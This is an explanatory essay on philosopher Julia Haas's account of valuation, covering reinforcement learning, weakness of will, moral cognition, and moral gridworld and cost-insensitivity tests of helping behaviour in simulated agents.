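# Julia Haas on moral cognition and evaluating the ethics of language models

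## Valuation: Haas's account of the mind

Julia Haas is a philosopher of cognitive science and neuroscience at Google DeepMind. She studies valuation, the process by which a mind rates things as better or worse. She first applied it to the philosophy of action, and later to moral psychology and the testing of language models. She began with weakness of will, the puzzle of how people can act against their better judgement. Her doctoral dissertation at Emory University, *Weakness of Will* (Haas 2014), discusses Plato, Spinoza and R. M. Hare, then sets out a theory based on computational models of decision. PhilPeople also lists a 2015 chapter on Spinoza's view of the same puzzle. Before moving to DeepMind, she held fellowships at Washington University in St. Louis and the Australian National University, and was an assistant professor of philosophy and neuroscience at Rhodes College, according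 to her biography at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute.

Haas's central claim is that a mind evaluates things as well as thinks about them. It continually represents them as better or worse, mostly without the person noticing. Haas states this view most fully in *The Evaluative Mind* (2023). She takes the idea, and nearly all her technical terms, from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time.

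### Reward and value

In a reinforcement learning problem an agent, the learner or decision-maker, chooses actions. An environment, meaning everything the agent cannot change at will, responds and puts the agent in a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. Reward is the immediate desirability of a state or action, written as a single number. Value looks further ahead: it is the discounted sum of the future reward that the agent can expect from a state or action, given its policy. For a state s and a policy π,

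V(s) = E( r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | s, π )

Here E stands for the expected amount, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

Haas explains the difference between reward and value with the example of making coffee. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't rewarding, but it has value because, under the policy of making coffee, it leads to drinking the coffee, which is rewarding. Suppose drinking brings a reward of 1, grinding and brewing bring none, and γ is 0.9. Then drinking has a value of 1, brewing 0.9 and grinding 0.81.

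An agent seldom knows these values in advance. Temporal-difference learning, one of many methods for finding them, works by comparing successive predictions. After moving from state s to state s′ and receiving a reward r, the agent revises its estimate for s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α( r + γV(s′) − V(s) )

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect, and α sets how far a single error moves the estimate. Haas borrows an illustration from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. On Monday, a forecaster gives Saturday a 90% chance of rain, and on Tuesday lowers the figure to 60%. The temporal-difference method corrects Monday's forecast on Tuesday, without waiting for Saturday's weather, by lowering the Monday forecast for later weeks with similar signs. With α at 0.1 and no discounting, the 30-point drop would lower that forecast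 from 90% to 87%.

A discovery about dopamine brought this mathematics into the study of living minds. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed in 1997 that the firing of dopamine neurons closely follows the temporal-difference error. In *Reinforcement learning* (2022), a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas surveys the research that followed on vision, attention, memory and economic choice. She adds two assumptions of her own to the computer scientists' framework. The first is that reinforcement learning captures something about biological minds, though she allows that brains may not literally run the algorithms. The second is that living minds assign reward to their own sensory observations, since no one writes the reward for an animal as an engineer does for a machine. She leaves open how they do it.

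### What valuation is, and what it is for

Valuation, in Haas's sense, is the automatic assignment of reward and value to things inside and outside the agent, relative to the agent's goals and context. The same cup of coffee is good first thing in the morning for someone who wants a productive day, and bad late at night for someone who wants to sleep. The process is subpersonal, meaning that it is part of the mind's causal machinery and not something the person decides to do. It is subjective only in the sense that it varies from one agent to another; Haas finds coffee rewarding and many people do not. Commodities, actions, whole policies, feelings and moods can all receive reward or value.

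Minds form these values in more than one way. Someone who walks to a door and finds a reward there learns to value the last step before the door, and eventually the earlier steps. A mind can also work out a value on the spot. A newcomer to London travelling from Green Park to Russell Square will value the blue line less after hearing that Holborn station is under renovation, without first experiencing a delay.

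Haas argues that the function of valuation is selection. At every stage from sensation to action, a mind has more options than it can take up: things to look at, memories to retrieve, computations to run, moves to make. She calls this the selection problem and proposes that minds solve it by drawing on reward and value. On her account, selection depends on valuation but is not the same thing, and the valuation may have happened long before, since a stored value can still guide a choice today. Allowing for this delay makes the account more plausible but harder to test.

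Haas applied her account early on to desire. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder argued in 2004 that to desire something for its own sake is to represent it as a reward. His theory deliberately leaves out instrumental desires, such as wanting to take the bus for the sake of the environment. Haas's version covers both kinds, because on her view an organism desires anything to which it attributes reward *or* value. She also suggests that philosophers may eventually do better to drop the notion of desire and use the two technical notions instead. Whether that is worth doing depends on what those notions help explain, and she has applied them longest to the puzzle of weakness of will.

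### Weakness of will and self-control

The puzzle of weakness of will comes from two plausible claims that contradict each other. The first is that people who judge A better than B, and believe they are free to do A, will try to do A rather than B if they try either. The second is that people sometimes try to do B even though they judge A better and believe they are free to do it. Brains Blog's online roundtable, *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, presents Haas's solution alongside several rivals.

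Haas holds that the mind has at least three decision systems working in parallel. A hardwired system moves us toward attractive things and away from harmful ones. A habitual system stores how well actions have turned out in the past. A deliberative system represents possible futures as a branching tree and searches for the best branch. Each system partly evaluates the options and estimates how accurate its evaluation is likely to be. The system with the highest estimated accuracy directs the choice. This selection takes no account of how good each system's favoured option looks, so a person can rate A above B on reflection and still do B.

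Donald Davidson's classic example is a man who remembers in bed that he has not brushed his teeth, judges that on balance it would be better to stay there, and gets up to brush them anyway. On Haas's analysis, the habitual system takes control because it has a long record of success in this situation, although tonight the deliberative system would produce the better choice. J. L. Austin's example is a helping of bombe, an iced dessert, which he eats against his better judgement but "with calm and even with finesse". Here Haas supposes that the thought of the bombe, coming early in the decision tree, sets off a hardwired response that prunes every branch without it. Austin can still foresee the bad consequences of eating it, but he no longer considers any alternative, which is why his lapse need not be hasty.

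In *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, Haas (2020) uses the same model to argue that people cannot act against their strongest desire while they have it. Once the contest between the systems is over, the losing systems no longer contribute a valuation, so nothing remains that could overrule the winner. She allows that people can control *very* strong desires, and do it better if they understand how the contest works. Sripada (2021) disagrees, arguing that a famished person can refuse food and a terrified one can stand still before a pit bull, by mental actions that stop the craving or the fear from taking effect. Much of this disagreement depends on how one defines a desire's strength. Haas in effect identifies the strongest desire with whatever the winning system values most, which almost immediately implies that nobody resists it. Someone who measures a desire's strength by its pull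 before the contest ends can accept the mechanism without accepting her conclusion.

In one of the roundtable's two more fundamental objections, Zina Ward describes a driver who means to go to a party but heads for work out of habit. The driver is absent-minded, not weak-willed. Haas can reply that weakness of will also requires judging at the time that one should act otherwise, but she then has to give up her looser statement that it occurs whenever the hardwired or habitual system takes control.

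Agnes Moors doubts the evidence for habits. She cites five failed attempts to find habit learning in human subjects, and argues that behaviour which looks habitual usually serves some unnoticed goal, as when a smoker who neglects a health goal is seeking relief from stress. If Moors is right, Haas's explanation of the toothbrushing is doubtful, but the mind still relies on valuation, since Moors's goal-directed process also weighs the values of outcomes. Even Sripada, who wants to restore a separate faculty of will, thinks it relies on an unconscious estimate of whether self-control is worthwhile. These critics dispute the architecture of three competing systems, but not the more basic idea of valuation.

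### The evidence for the weaker thesis

Haas calls this more basic idea the weaker thesis. She holds that a mind computes over facts as better or worse, as well as over the facts themselves, and that this is fundamental to its being the mind it is. She defends the thesis on three grounds, the broadest being a survey of neuroscience. Researchers have linked the brain's reward system to eating and reproduction, to working memory and the estimation of time, to speech, and to all learned behaviour. Reward also guides where people look, and guides attention more precisely than location or salience does. But a brain system can take part in a capacity without doing any of the selecting, so the thesis needs support from more specific results.

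Her second argument for the thesis is that it yields better predictions than its competitors, and the best developed case is binocular rivalry. When an experimenter shows a face to one eye and a house to the other, the viewer sees the face, then the house, then the face again, rather than a blend. *Predictive coding explains binocular rivalry* (Hohwy, Roepstorff and Friston, 2008) explains this using predictive processing, the theory that brains work by predicting their sensory input and correcting the errors. A combined face-and-house would fit the input best, but past experience makes such an object extremely improbable, so the brain settles on one image. But a face accounts for only half of the input. The unexplained half produces a strong error signal in favour of the house, so perception switches to the house, and the same process then switches it back.

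That explanation leaves out reward, but reward affects what viewers see. In experiments that three research groups published between 2012 and 2015, viewers tended to see an image first, or for longer, when it was associated with reward. When Wilbertz and colleagues paired one image with punishment, viewers saw the other image more. The punishment result is especially important because a punishment is as informative as a reward. If the brain were merely using the pairing as extra information, one might expect viewers to see the punished image more as well.

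In *The Evaluative Mind* Haas presents these findings as something that predictive processing struggles to explain even in hindsight. She conceded more in earlier work. In a talk announced in Brains Blog's *Julia Haas on Revisiting Binocular Rivalry* (2019), and in *Can Hierarchical Predictive Coding Explain Binocular Rivalry?* (2021), she granted that a modified predictive account may accommodate reward by treating it as a form of optimism bias. But that account would have to give up a claim the theory's proponents care about, that perception aims to get the world right. The experiments therefore do not refute predictive processing, but they push its defenders towards admitting that perception also serves the perceiver's goals, which is most of what Haas wants from the case.

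Psychopathy provides another, weaker comparison. Many psychologists regard it as a disorder of empathy. Haas proposes that it is a disorder of valuation, perhaps an inability to foresee bad outcomes or to learn from them. If so, people with psychopathic traits should also do badly at plain economic choices. She cites a 2008 study by Mahmut, Homewood and Stevenson that used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from several decks and must learn that the decks with the largest wins lose money in the long run. People with psychopathic traits did worse, as she predicts. But the study concerned non-criminals with high psychopathy scores, and the task does not separate the two kinds of theory cleanly. Failure on it can also be explained by missing emotional signals, which is how Antonio Damasio, whose laboratory introduced the task, explained it.

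The third argument for the account draws on evidence from disease. Haas picks a capacity that reward influences, finds a disease that disrupts the reward system, and asks whether patients lose some of the capacity. Prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later, improves when money depends on it. Parkinson's disease damages the reward system, so patients should have trouble with prospective memory. A number of studies have found that they do, especially in forming an intention and in starting to carry it out, though Haas acknowledges two studies with contrary evidence. Parkinson's also impairs executive function, however, and poor planning could produce the same lapses even if valuation were intact. A sharper test would vary the reward. If faulty valuation causes the lapses, the promise of money should help patients less than it helps healthy people.

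Haas compares her conclusion to the claim that lots and lots of swans are white. Disconfirming it would take a meaningful number of cases in which a mind clearly selects without valuation playing any part. She doesn't say how many, and such cases will be hard to identify because even a partial contribution from valuation, or a value stored years ago, is enough to save the thesis. Her guide for philosophers contains one candidate, which is that chickens will keep pecking for hundreds of trials at a feeder that gives no seed. In her work on weakness of will, Haas says the hardwired system that produces such behaviour evaluates the options. But she defines valuation as dependent on goal and context, and the pecking hardly responds to changed circumstances. Either she has to loosen the definition or the chickens are a counterexample, though only a small one.

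### Why she stops short of "reward is enough"

Haas considers two versions of a stronger thesis and rejects both. The scope version says that valuation guides *all* selection in the mind. She objects that no amount of evidence could establish this and that one counterexample would refute it. This objection is odd on its own, since scientists usually see it as a strength of a hypothesis that a single result could refute it. Her better reason is that she thinks the claim is probably false, because the evolved mind is messy and some of its capacities are likely to be by-products that have little to do with value.

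According to the priority version, thinking rests on evaluation, and people have their memories and beliefs because of what they assess as better or worse. Episodic memory, on this view, exists to preserve what will be useful for later action, not to record the past as it happened. The idea might even explain flashbulb memories, the unusually detailed recollections that people report of shocking events. After a trauma it is unclear which details will matter, so the mind keeps them all. Haas finds this appealing, but she worries that if a theorist can describe any behaviour as maximising reward, no observation could count against the claim. She also distrusts theories that reduce the whole mind to one thing, whether prediction, imagination or value.

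The same caution separates her from "reward is enough", a hypothesis that David Silver and colleagues advanced in 2021. They conjecture that maximising reward is sufficient to drive most if not all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. Haas finds three claims in it: that reward maximisation is the way to understand intelligence, that intelligent processes simply are reward-maximising processes, and that the pursuit of reward causes abilities such as perception and language to emerge. The priority version of her thesis would be compatible with the first claim. It does not imply the other two, because even at its strongest her view concerns the function and scope of one process, and a process can steer perception without having caused it to emerge. She does credit Silver and colleagues with a hypothesis that engineers can test, at least indirectly,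 by trying to build general intelligence from reinforcement learning alone.

### What reward is in a living creature

Both views take reward for granted, but it is not obvious what counts as reward for an animal. Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield called this the paradox of reward in 2019. A video game awards points, but an animal in nature has only sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and must infer how valuable these are. Haas mentions two possible answers. Animals may have evolved mechanisms that turn certain sensations into signals of pleasure, or people may set their own goals and register reward according to how close they have come to reaching them. She thinks both could be true and doesn't commit to either.

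In the symposium talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) finds both answers inadequate. In standard reinforcement learning, reward both corrects the agent's estimates and is what the agent tries to maximise. Innate signals from food, sex or injury are well suited to correcting estimates but poorly suited to being maximised. If people aimed to maximise them, science and love would be only means of triggering the signal, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that triggers it directly. Acquired goals, such as the flourishing of one's children, are better things to aim at. But people presumably learn such goals, and on the standard account learning requires a goal already in place.

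De Font-Reaulx therefore separates the two roles. On this account, a reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind estimates and tries to maximise, much as a signal from the retina is evidence about distance. Other evidence can also change the estimate, as when someone who wants a doughnut reads "600 calories" and wants it less. In the formal version, a hidden parameter fixes basic value, and temporal-difference learning still converges on the right values so long as the signal is accurate on average. It fails when the signal is systematically misleading, as sweetness would be for an agent whose basic value is healthy eating, and ordinary people seem to be in much the same position.

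The proposal exposes a gap in Haas's account. If minds simply assign reward, as she assumes, it is hard to say what would make an assignment *mistaken*. Yet she explains depression partly by the underestimation of rewards, and an underestimate must be lower than some correct value. Basic value would supply that standard, and nothing in the weaker thesis excludes it. But the standard would be limited, because de Font-Reaulx defines basic value purely by its role in motivation. A man who optimises for holiness fits the theory whether or not anything is holy. Haas can stay neutral on whether the things a mind rates as better really are better while she is explaining which image a viewer sees or why a man gets out of bed to brush his teeth. It is harder to stay neutral about moral judgement, which she also traces to valuation, because there people want to know the answer.

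## Moral judgement as valuation, and the fairness gridworld

The philosopher Joshua May argues in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018) that moral judgement is largely a form of reasoning. People's judgements of an action depend on its consequences, whether someone does harm in person, and whether the harm is a means or a side effect. May takes this as evidence that people apply rules to the facts and infer a verdict, often quickly and without noticing. In *Valuation mechanisms in moral cognition*, a commentary on the book, Haas (2019) accepts the evidence but proposes that people respond to consequences and personal harm through valuation, the automatic assignment of reward and value. On her view, the mechanisms are domain-general, meaning that people also use them for choices unrelated to morality.

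Neuroscience gives this proposal some support. Amitai Shenhav and Joshua Greene reported in 2010 that people making moral judgements use general valuation mechanisms to combine the probability and size of an outcome. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, show weaker emotional responses when they decide how to treat others, and also when they choose where to eat or try to win points in a card game. In the chapter *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* (2022), Haas and three co-authors, including May and Workman, conclude that people seem to use the same algorithms and neural mechanisms to choose a car and to assign blame for wrongdoing.

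Shared machinery does not exclude rules, however. To tell whether a death was the means to a rescue or a side effect of it, a person has to work out what caused what and what the agent intended. Assigning a low value to harm does not answer those questions. Haas can attribute these inferences to the deliberative system, but her account then contains much of what May calls reasoning. In *Defending optimistic rationalism*, a reply to the book's commentators, May (2019) elaborates this conception of reasoning and argues that rationalism can capture insights claimed by its rivals, who trace morality to feeling or desire.

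The two views might still predict different judgements when someone's rewards change but their principles do not. Suppose a manager starts to earn a bonus from a practice she considers exploitative. If moral judgement is valuation, the practice should gradually seem less bad to her. May could attribute the same change to rationalisation, so an experiment would have to rule that out before its result could support Haas's view.

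### Two decision systems or three

The psychologist Fiery Cushman had already based a theory of moral judgement on reinforcement learning. Cushman (2013) distinguishes model-free from model-based learning, which correspond to the habitual and deliberative systems in Haas's work on weakness of will. Model-free learning does not record what made an action good or bad, whereas model-based learning attaches values to outcomes and uses a causal model to predict them.

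Cushman applies the distinction to two well-known thought experiments. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a person into the trolley's path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the person, though either act kills one and saves five. Cushman proposes that the model-free system gives pushing a low value, whatever its results, because direct physical harm has reliably led to punishment in the past, while throwing a switch has not. Habit would also explain why American tourists keep tipping in countries where no custom requires it.

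Cushman's later version combines the model-free system with rules that people learn from their society. In a chapter published in 2020, Haas argues that moral cognition depends on at least three decision systems, and that their interactions explain both its successes and its routine failures. By moral cognition she means everyday moral experience, including emotions such as anger and shame. She treats building and defending general principles, as philosophers do in journals, as a separate capacity, which narrows her disagreement with May.

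The third system, called Pavlovian, is hardwired. It is a problem for Cushman's account because an evolved aversion to hurting people at close range would explain the response to Footbridge just as well as a learned one. May and colleagues suggest giving people the trolley problem repeatedly. A gradual change in their answers would point to the model-free system, which updates slowly, and a fixed answer would point to the Pavlovian one. But a model-free value changes only when something good or bad follows the action, and an imagined push has no consequences for the person imagining it, so the experimenter would have to supply some.

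Haas draws on Crockett's *Models of morality* (2013), which had already added the Pavlovian system to the model-based and model-free systems. On Crockett's account, each system's score in effect counts as a vote. As an invented example, suppose the model-based system scores each rescue by lives saved minus lives lost, giving +4 in both Switch and Footbridge, while the model-free and Pavlovian systems each score pushing someone at −3. Switch then totals +4 and Footbridge −2, so people accept Switch and reject Footbridge. The account also implies that people should accept pushing someone if it saves enough lives. With ten people on the track instead of five, Footbridge totals +3.

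The idea that several systems jointly determine a judgement is hard to reconcile with Haas's account of weakness of will, in which one system takes control and the others contribute nothing further. If the Pavlovian system had sole control in Footbridge, adding people to the track would not change the judgement unless it changed which system was in control. Haas needs to say when the systems combine their outputs and when one takes over, because the two arrangements predict different judgements.

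### Moral valuationism

Haas calls her general theory moral valuationism. Her website lists a draft paper that defends it. According to the summary there, the theory explains the trolley problems and moral dumbfounding, as well as why moral attitudes keep changing, how moral cognition develops in early childhood, and how disease affects it.

Moral dumbfounding fits the valuation account best. Most people condemn cleaning a toilet with the national flag, or eating a pet killed by a car, but many cannot say what is wrong with these acts. A model-free value does not include the reasons behind it, so a person could be sure that an action is bad without being able to say why.

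The evidence from childhood is harder to assess. May and colleagues describe experiments in which infants prefer a puppet that helps others to one that hinders them. By the age of four, children judge actions by their outcomes, intended or not, and over the next few years they give more weight to intention. Haas could place the infants' preference in the hardwired system and the growing attention to intention in the deliberative one. The ease of that assignment is a weakness, because a theory with three systems can fit most sequences of development unless each system's role is fixed in advance.

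*Resource-rational contractualism*, a newer rival, is meant to avoid the problem with a single principle. It proposes that people look for mutually beneficial agreements using limited time and mental effort, and that this largely unifies what other theorists describe as conflicting systems. It also offers an explanation of how people judge cases unlike any they have met, where a history of reward gives little guidance. Haas would have to leave such cases mostly to the deliberative system.

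### The fairness gridworld

If moral judgement uses the same valuation as other choices, a machine that learns from reward might learn it too. Haas presents this as an answer to the translation problem, which is how to put insights about human norms and values into a form that artificial systems can use. Haas (2020) argues in *Passing the Moral Turing Test* that the problem is more tractable than people previously thought. Researchers can use reinforcement learning to study human moral cognition, then use what they find to design artificial agents.

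A longer theoretical article, *Moral Gridworlds* (2020), proposes environments in which agents could do this learning, but doesn't report training any. A gridworld is a simple simulated grid of cells in which a learning agent moves and acts. Researchers at DeepMind used gridworlds in 2017 to pose problems in AI safety. In Haas's versions, according to the abstract on PhilPeople, agents "learn to value and respond to moral content and contexts". In her worked example, which is about fairness, the agent has to learn a trade-off between monetary profit and fair dealing, in a task that lasts for an indefinite period but eventually ends.

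Haas takes the trade-off from the ultimatum game, which economists have studied since 1982. One player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares; if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Responders often refuse low offers, giving up money rather than accepting an unfair split. If they cared only about money, they would accept any offer above zero. Their behaviour is the benchmark for the gridworld, so researchers can compare what an agent learns to do with what people do.

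As an illustration, with numbers that are not Haas's, suppose one player offers another, the responder, a share of ten coins. The responder's payoff is the coins received minus 0.5 times the gap between the two shares, a simplified version of a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Refusing gives a payoff of 0. The responder therefore refuses an offer of 2, which leaves a gap of 6 and yields 2 − 3 = −1, but accepts an offer of 4, which leaves a gap of 2 and yields 4 − 1 = 3.

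| Offer | Gap between shares | Responder's payoff | Response | Proposer's coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | −1 | refuses | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | accepts | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | accepts | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | accepts | 5 |

A proposer that learned by trial and error to make as much money as possible would settle on an offer of 3. It would give away more than the minimum because lower offers earn nothing, not because it values fairness. To value fairness for its own sake, an agent needs a reward for fairness as well as for money.

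### Learning the trade-off or writing it down

The 0.5 in the example is a hand-written specification of fairness that fixes in advance how much money an equal split is worth. Haas prefers multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a separate reward for each objective and learns how different policies trade the objectives off against each other. If the proposer receives one reward for the coins it keeps and a separate negative reward for the gap, offers of 3, 4 and 5 bring (7, −4), (6, −2) and (5, 0). None of these is better than another on both rewards, so the agent can keep all three as candidates and choose among them according to the circumstances.

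*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) makes the usual argument against hand-written rules, that they are hard to define precisely and may contradict one another, especially in complex social environments. Haas adds that researchers may want to model honesty alongside money and fairness, and that a three-way trade-off would be another reason to let the agent learn.

Experiments with a later moral gridworld support only part of this case. In one task in *AMULED*, an agent has to reach some milk as quickly as possible, and there are crying and sleeping babies along the way. Agents rewarded only for reaching the milk ignored the babies. A hand-written reward of 1 for going to a crying baby and −1 for going to a sleeping one worked better than training the agent on moral feedback, though the feedback also brought it close to perfect. Setting the relative size of the rewards became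 difficult only in more complex tasks. The trade-off between profit and fairness is simple, so the advantage Haas expects from learning may not appear until a gridworld contains many more considerations.

Multi-objective learning also still requires some specification, because someone has to decide which events in the gridworld earn the fairness reward. The method doesn't select one of the candidate policies by itself either. Suppose the agent multiplies the gap by a fixed weight and subtracts the result from its coins. Each extra coin it offers, up to an equal split, leaves it with one coin fewer and narrows the gap by 2. Its best offer is 3 if the weight is below 0.5 and 5 if the weight is above 0.5. No weight makes 4 the single best offer, yet people commonly offer about 40% of the sum. To match them, the agent would need more than the right weight, such as uncertainty about which offers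 a responder will refuse.

In another draft, Haas and the philosopher Colin Klein argue that two kinds of moral problem call for different machine-learning approaches. People solve the first kind by matching a pattern, while the second requires constant adjustment to an uncertain world.

### Human behaviour as a benchmark

In a note to *Moral Gridworlds*, Haas concedes that the ultimatum game appears to track fairness but does not explain how fairness works. She thinks tracking is enough for a benchmark, and that building the gridworld may be a way to start looking inside the "black box". But a behavioural benchmark can mislead, because the money-maximising proposer in the example makes an offer that someone with a modest concern for fairness might also make.

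*Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022) trained agents to play the ultimatum game against a simulated human responder, and the agents learned to adapt their behaviour to the responder's emotional state. A considerate person and a skilled swindler would both do this, so telling them apart requires a test of motive. Haas and her colleagues later tried such a test on trained agents in *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023).

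The benchmark also varies between societies. Joseph Henrich and colleagues, whose research Haas cites, ran the game in small-scale societies. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, proposers offered about a quarter of the sum on average, and responders almost never refused. The Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt whales together, offered more than half on average. In two groups in Papua New Guinea, the Au and the Gnau, responders sometimes refused offers of more than half. A learning agent could handle this variation better than a fixed rule, since it could learn each group's norm from that group's behaviour. But it could not tell from behaviour alone whether people accept low offers because they think them fair or because they are used to getting little.

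The Moral Turing Test has a similar limitation. Alan Turing suggested judging a machine by whether a questioner can tell it from a person in conversation. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version, in which the questioner asks only about morality. Because a machine might give itself away by being better than people, they also considered a variant in which the judge compares the two agents' actions and says which agent is less moral. Both versions measure the machine against ordinary human conduct, so an agent that exploited weak bargaining partners about as often as people do could pass.

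Moral psychology alone cannot settle whether human conduct is a good enough standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes the traditional objection that no psychological "is" can generate a moral "ought", but also describes philosophers who think the science has consequences for ethics. May and colleagues call the gap between how people form moral beliefs and how they ought to form them "dreaded", but think neuroscience can help with it if researchers are careful. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help in designing moral AI*, a report on a seminar Haas gave in Toronto, distinguishes whether AI should include elements of morality from whether it can.

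Those questions are hard to keep apart in *Moral Gridworlds* because Haas also recommends the approach for value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. Anyone who trains a fairness agent has to choose whose behaviour it should match, and what it should do when a Machiguenga responder meets a Lamalera proposer. Averaging everyone's offers would also be a moral choice, and the offers alone are no reason to prefer it.

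## Acting for the right reason: a test based on cost

A proposer in the ultimatum game may offer a decent share because it is fair, or only because the other player would reject a low offer and leave the proposer with nothing. People care a great deal about such differences in motive. George Newman and Daylian Cain reported in 2014 that people think worse of volunteering at a charity for selfish reasons, such as impressing a potential date, than of not volunteering at all.

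Judgements like this depend on intentions, and an artificial agent may have nothing that corresponds to an intention. In *The Puzzle of Evaluating Moral Cognition in Artificial Agents* (2023), Reinecke, Mao and colleagues, including Haas, ask what measure of moral behaviour could then apply to both people and machines. A few AI systems, such as a 2022 program that plays the board game Diplomacy, have a component that one might call an intention, but most do not. Researchers who can inspect every weight in a neural network still struggle to explain why it acts as it does.

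Haas and her colleagues therefore turn to behaviour. People cannot observe each other's intentions either, so they infer them from what others do. The same inference might be useful for a machine even if nothing inside it resembles an intention. In 2022 Laura Weidinger, Madeline Reinecke and Haas proposed a framework for this kind of assessment, which breaks moral cognition into parts small enough to test separately. One such part is whether an agent helps when it gets no reward.

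They modelled their approach on research with infants and animals, who cannot explain their motives. Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) drew on the same tradition to study LaMDA, a Google language model. They recommend experiments from child psychology because psychologists designed them to distinguish the capacities that underlie a behaviour.

### Measuring motivation by effort

If asked why he volunteers, the charity volunteer might lie or might not know. *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, by Yiran Mao, Reinecke, Haas and four colleagues, suggests changing his circumstances instead. The charity could send his date to work elsewhere, or make his shifts longer. If he quits as soon as the date leaves, he was probably there for the date, but if he carries on, he appears to care about the work. The test uses cost insensitivity, or persistence in a behaviour as it becomes more costly,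 as a sign of what motivates that behaviour.

The method comes from experiments on animals. In a progressive ratio experiment, an animal has to work harder for each successive reward, for example by making 2 responses, then 4, 8, 16 and 32. Researchers treat the point at which it gives up, called the break point, as the most effort the animal will make for that reward. Another design puts a small reward in one arm of a T-shaped maze and a large one in the other. Once the animal has learned where they are, the experimenter puts a barrier in front of the large reward and counts how often the animal climbs over it. In a third design, called effort discounting, each time the animal chooses the large reward, the experimenter raises the barrier or shrinks that reward, until the animal settles for the small one. This shows when the two options are equally attractive.

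Persistence alone would be a poor sign of moral motivation, because some individuals persist at everything. Mao and colleagues therefore compare two behaviours, one morally relevant and one morally neutral. To conclude that one individual is acting more morally than another, they require both of the following:

- greater cost insensitivity in the morally relevant behaviour;
- ordinary, adaptive sensitivity to cost in the morally neutral behaviour.

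Suppose Ana and Ben each help at a food bank ten times a month when it is ten minutes away, and eight times a month after it moves an hour away. Each also visits a favourite café ten times a month. When the café moves an hour away, Ana's visits fall to two a month, but Ben's fall only to eight. Ana's persistence is specific to helping, while Ben may just not mind travelling. Someone who looked only at their food bank visits could not have seen this difference.

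Comparing behaviours within each individual also makes it easier to compare a person with a machine, since nobody has to decide how many steps in a simulation equal an hour on a bus. But the test doesn't determine which behaviours are morally relevant, so someone still has to decide that beforehand.

### The tall agent and the short agent

To test the method, the researchers adapted an environment called "daycare" from Melting Pot, a collection of simulated social situations. It is a simple two-dimensional world, like the fairness gridworld Haas had proposed. The idea came from experiments by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, in which toddlers would leave a fun toy to fetch an object for an adult.

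Two agents live among trees and shrubs that bear red or yellow fruit. The tall agent can pick from both kinds of plant and digest both kinds of fruit, but cannot tell the colours apart. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit and reach only the shrubs, where its attempts to grasp a fruit succeed 30% of the time. It cannot tell trees from shrubs, so it may reach for fruit it cannot get.

The tall agent can feed itself without any help, whereas the short agent depends on the tall one for fruit from the trees. Since the tall agent cannot see which fruit is yellow, the short agent has to signal what it needs, and it does this by trying to pick it. The researchers count a helping event when three things happen in order:

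1. The short agent tries to grasp a yellow fruit and fails.
2. The tall agent picks that fruit and drops it.
3. The short agent picks it up and eats it.

The size of a barren strip, called the "desert", determines how much a tall agent gives up by helping. At size 0 there is no desert and the two fruits grow side by side. At larger sizes, up to 20, yellow fruit grows only at the top of the world and red fruit only at the bottom. Agents cannot eat while crossing, so a tall agent that leaves its best route to help misses more meals when the desert is wider.

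The agents are small neural networks that the researchers trained for this world in 2023, not language models. Haas and others later framed the problem for language models as one of moral competence. Each agent learned by memory-based meta-reinforcement learning. During training, reward changes the network's weights across many versions of the task. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, but a memory component tracks the current situation, so the agent can still adapt to new conditions.

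A fixed habit of helping would reveal little about how an agent responds to cost. The desert's size was 0 or an odd number from 1 to 15 in training, and an even number from 0 to 20 in the test. Every test cost above zero was therefore new to the agents, and 16, 18 and 20 were higher than any in training.

### Three degrees of concern

The short agents earned reward only for the fruit they ate. The researchers trained three tall agents, A, B and C, with an extra term that penalised getting ahead of the partner. At each step t, a tall agent received

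r′(t) = r(t) − β · max( R_tall(t) − R_short(t), 0 )

r(t) is the tall agent's reward from fruit at that step. R is a running total of each agent's recent reward, R(t) = 0.975 · R(t−1) + r(t), so a fruit's contribution halves about every 27 steps. The penalty applies only while the tall agent's total is the larger, and β sets the penalty's weight. The formula adapts the work of Fehr and Schmidt, the economists behind the ultimatum-game example.

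Suppose a fruit is worth 1 and the tall agent has just eaten one, bringing the running totals to 4 for the tall agent and 1 for the short agent. The table shows the penalty and net reward for that step, and how each agent behaved in the actual test.

| Agent | β | Penalty | Net reward | Helping as the desert grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1.25 | consistently more than B |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | less than A |
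| C | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | none |

All three agents helped less, or not at all, as the cost rose, but those with a heavier penalty for getting ahead kept helping at higher costs. Mao and colleagues interpret this as a difference in cost insensitivity. But an agent can help more at every cost without being less sensitive to cost. If one agent's helping falls from ten events to five and another's falls from four to two, both have halved their help. The contrast with Agent C is clearer, because it stopped helping altogether.

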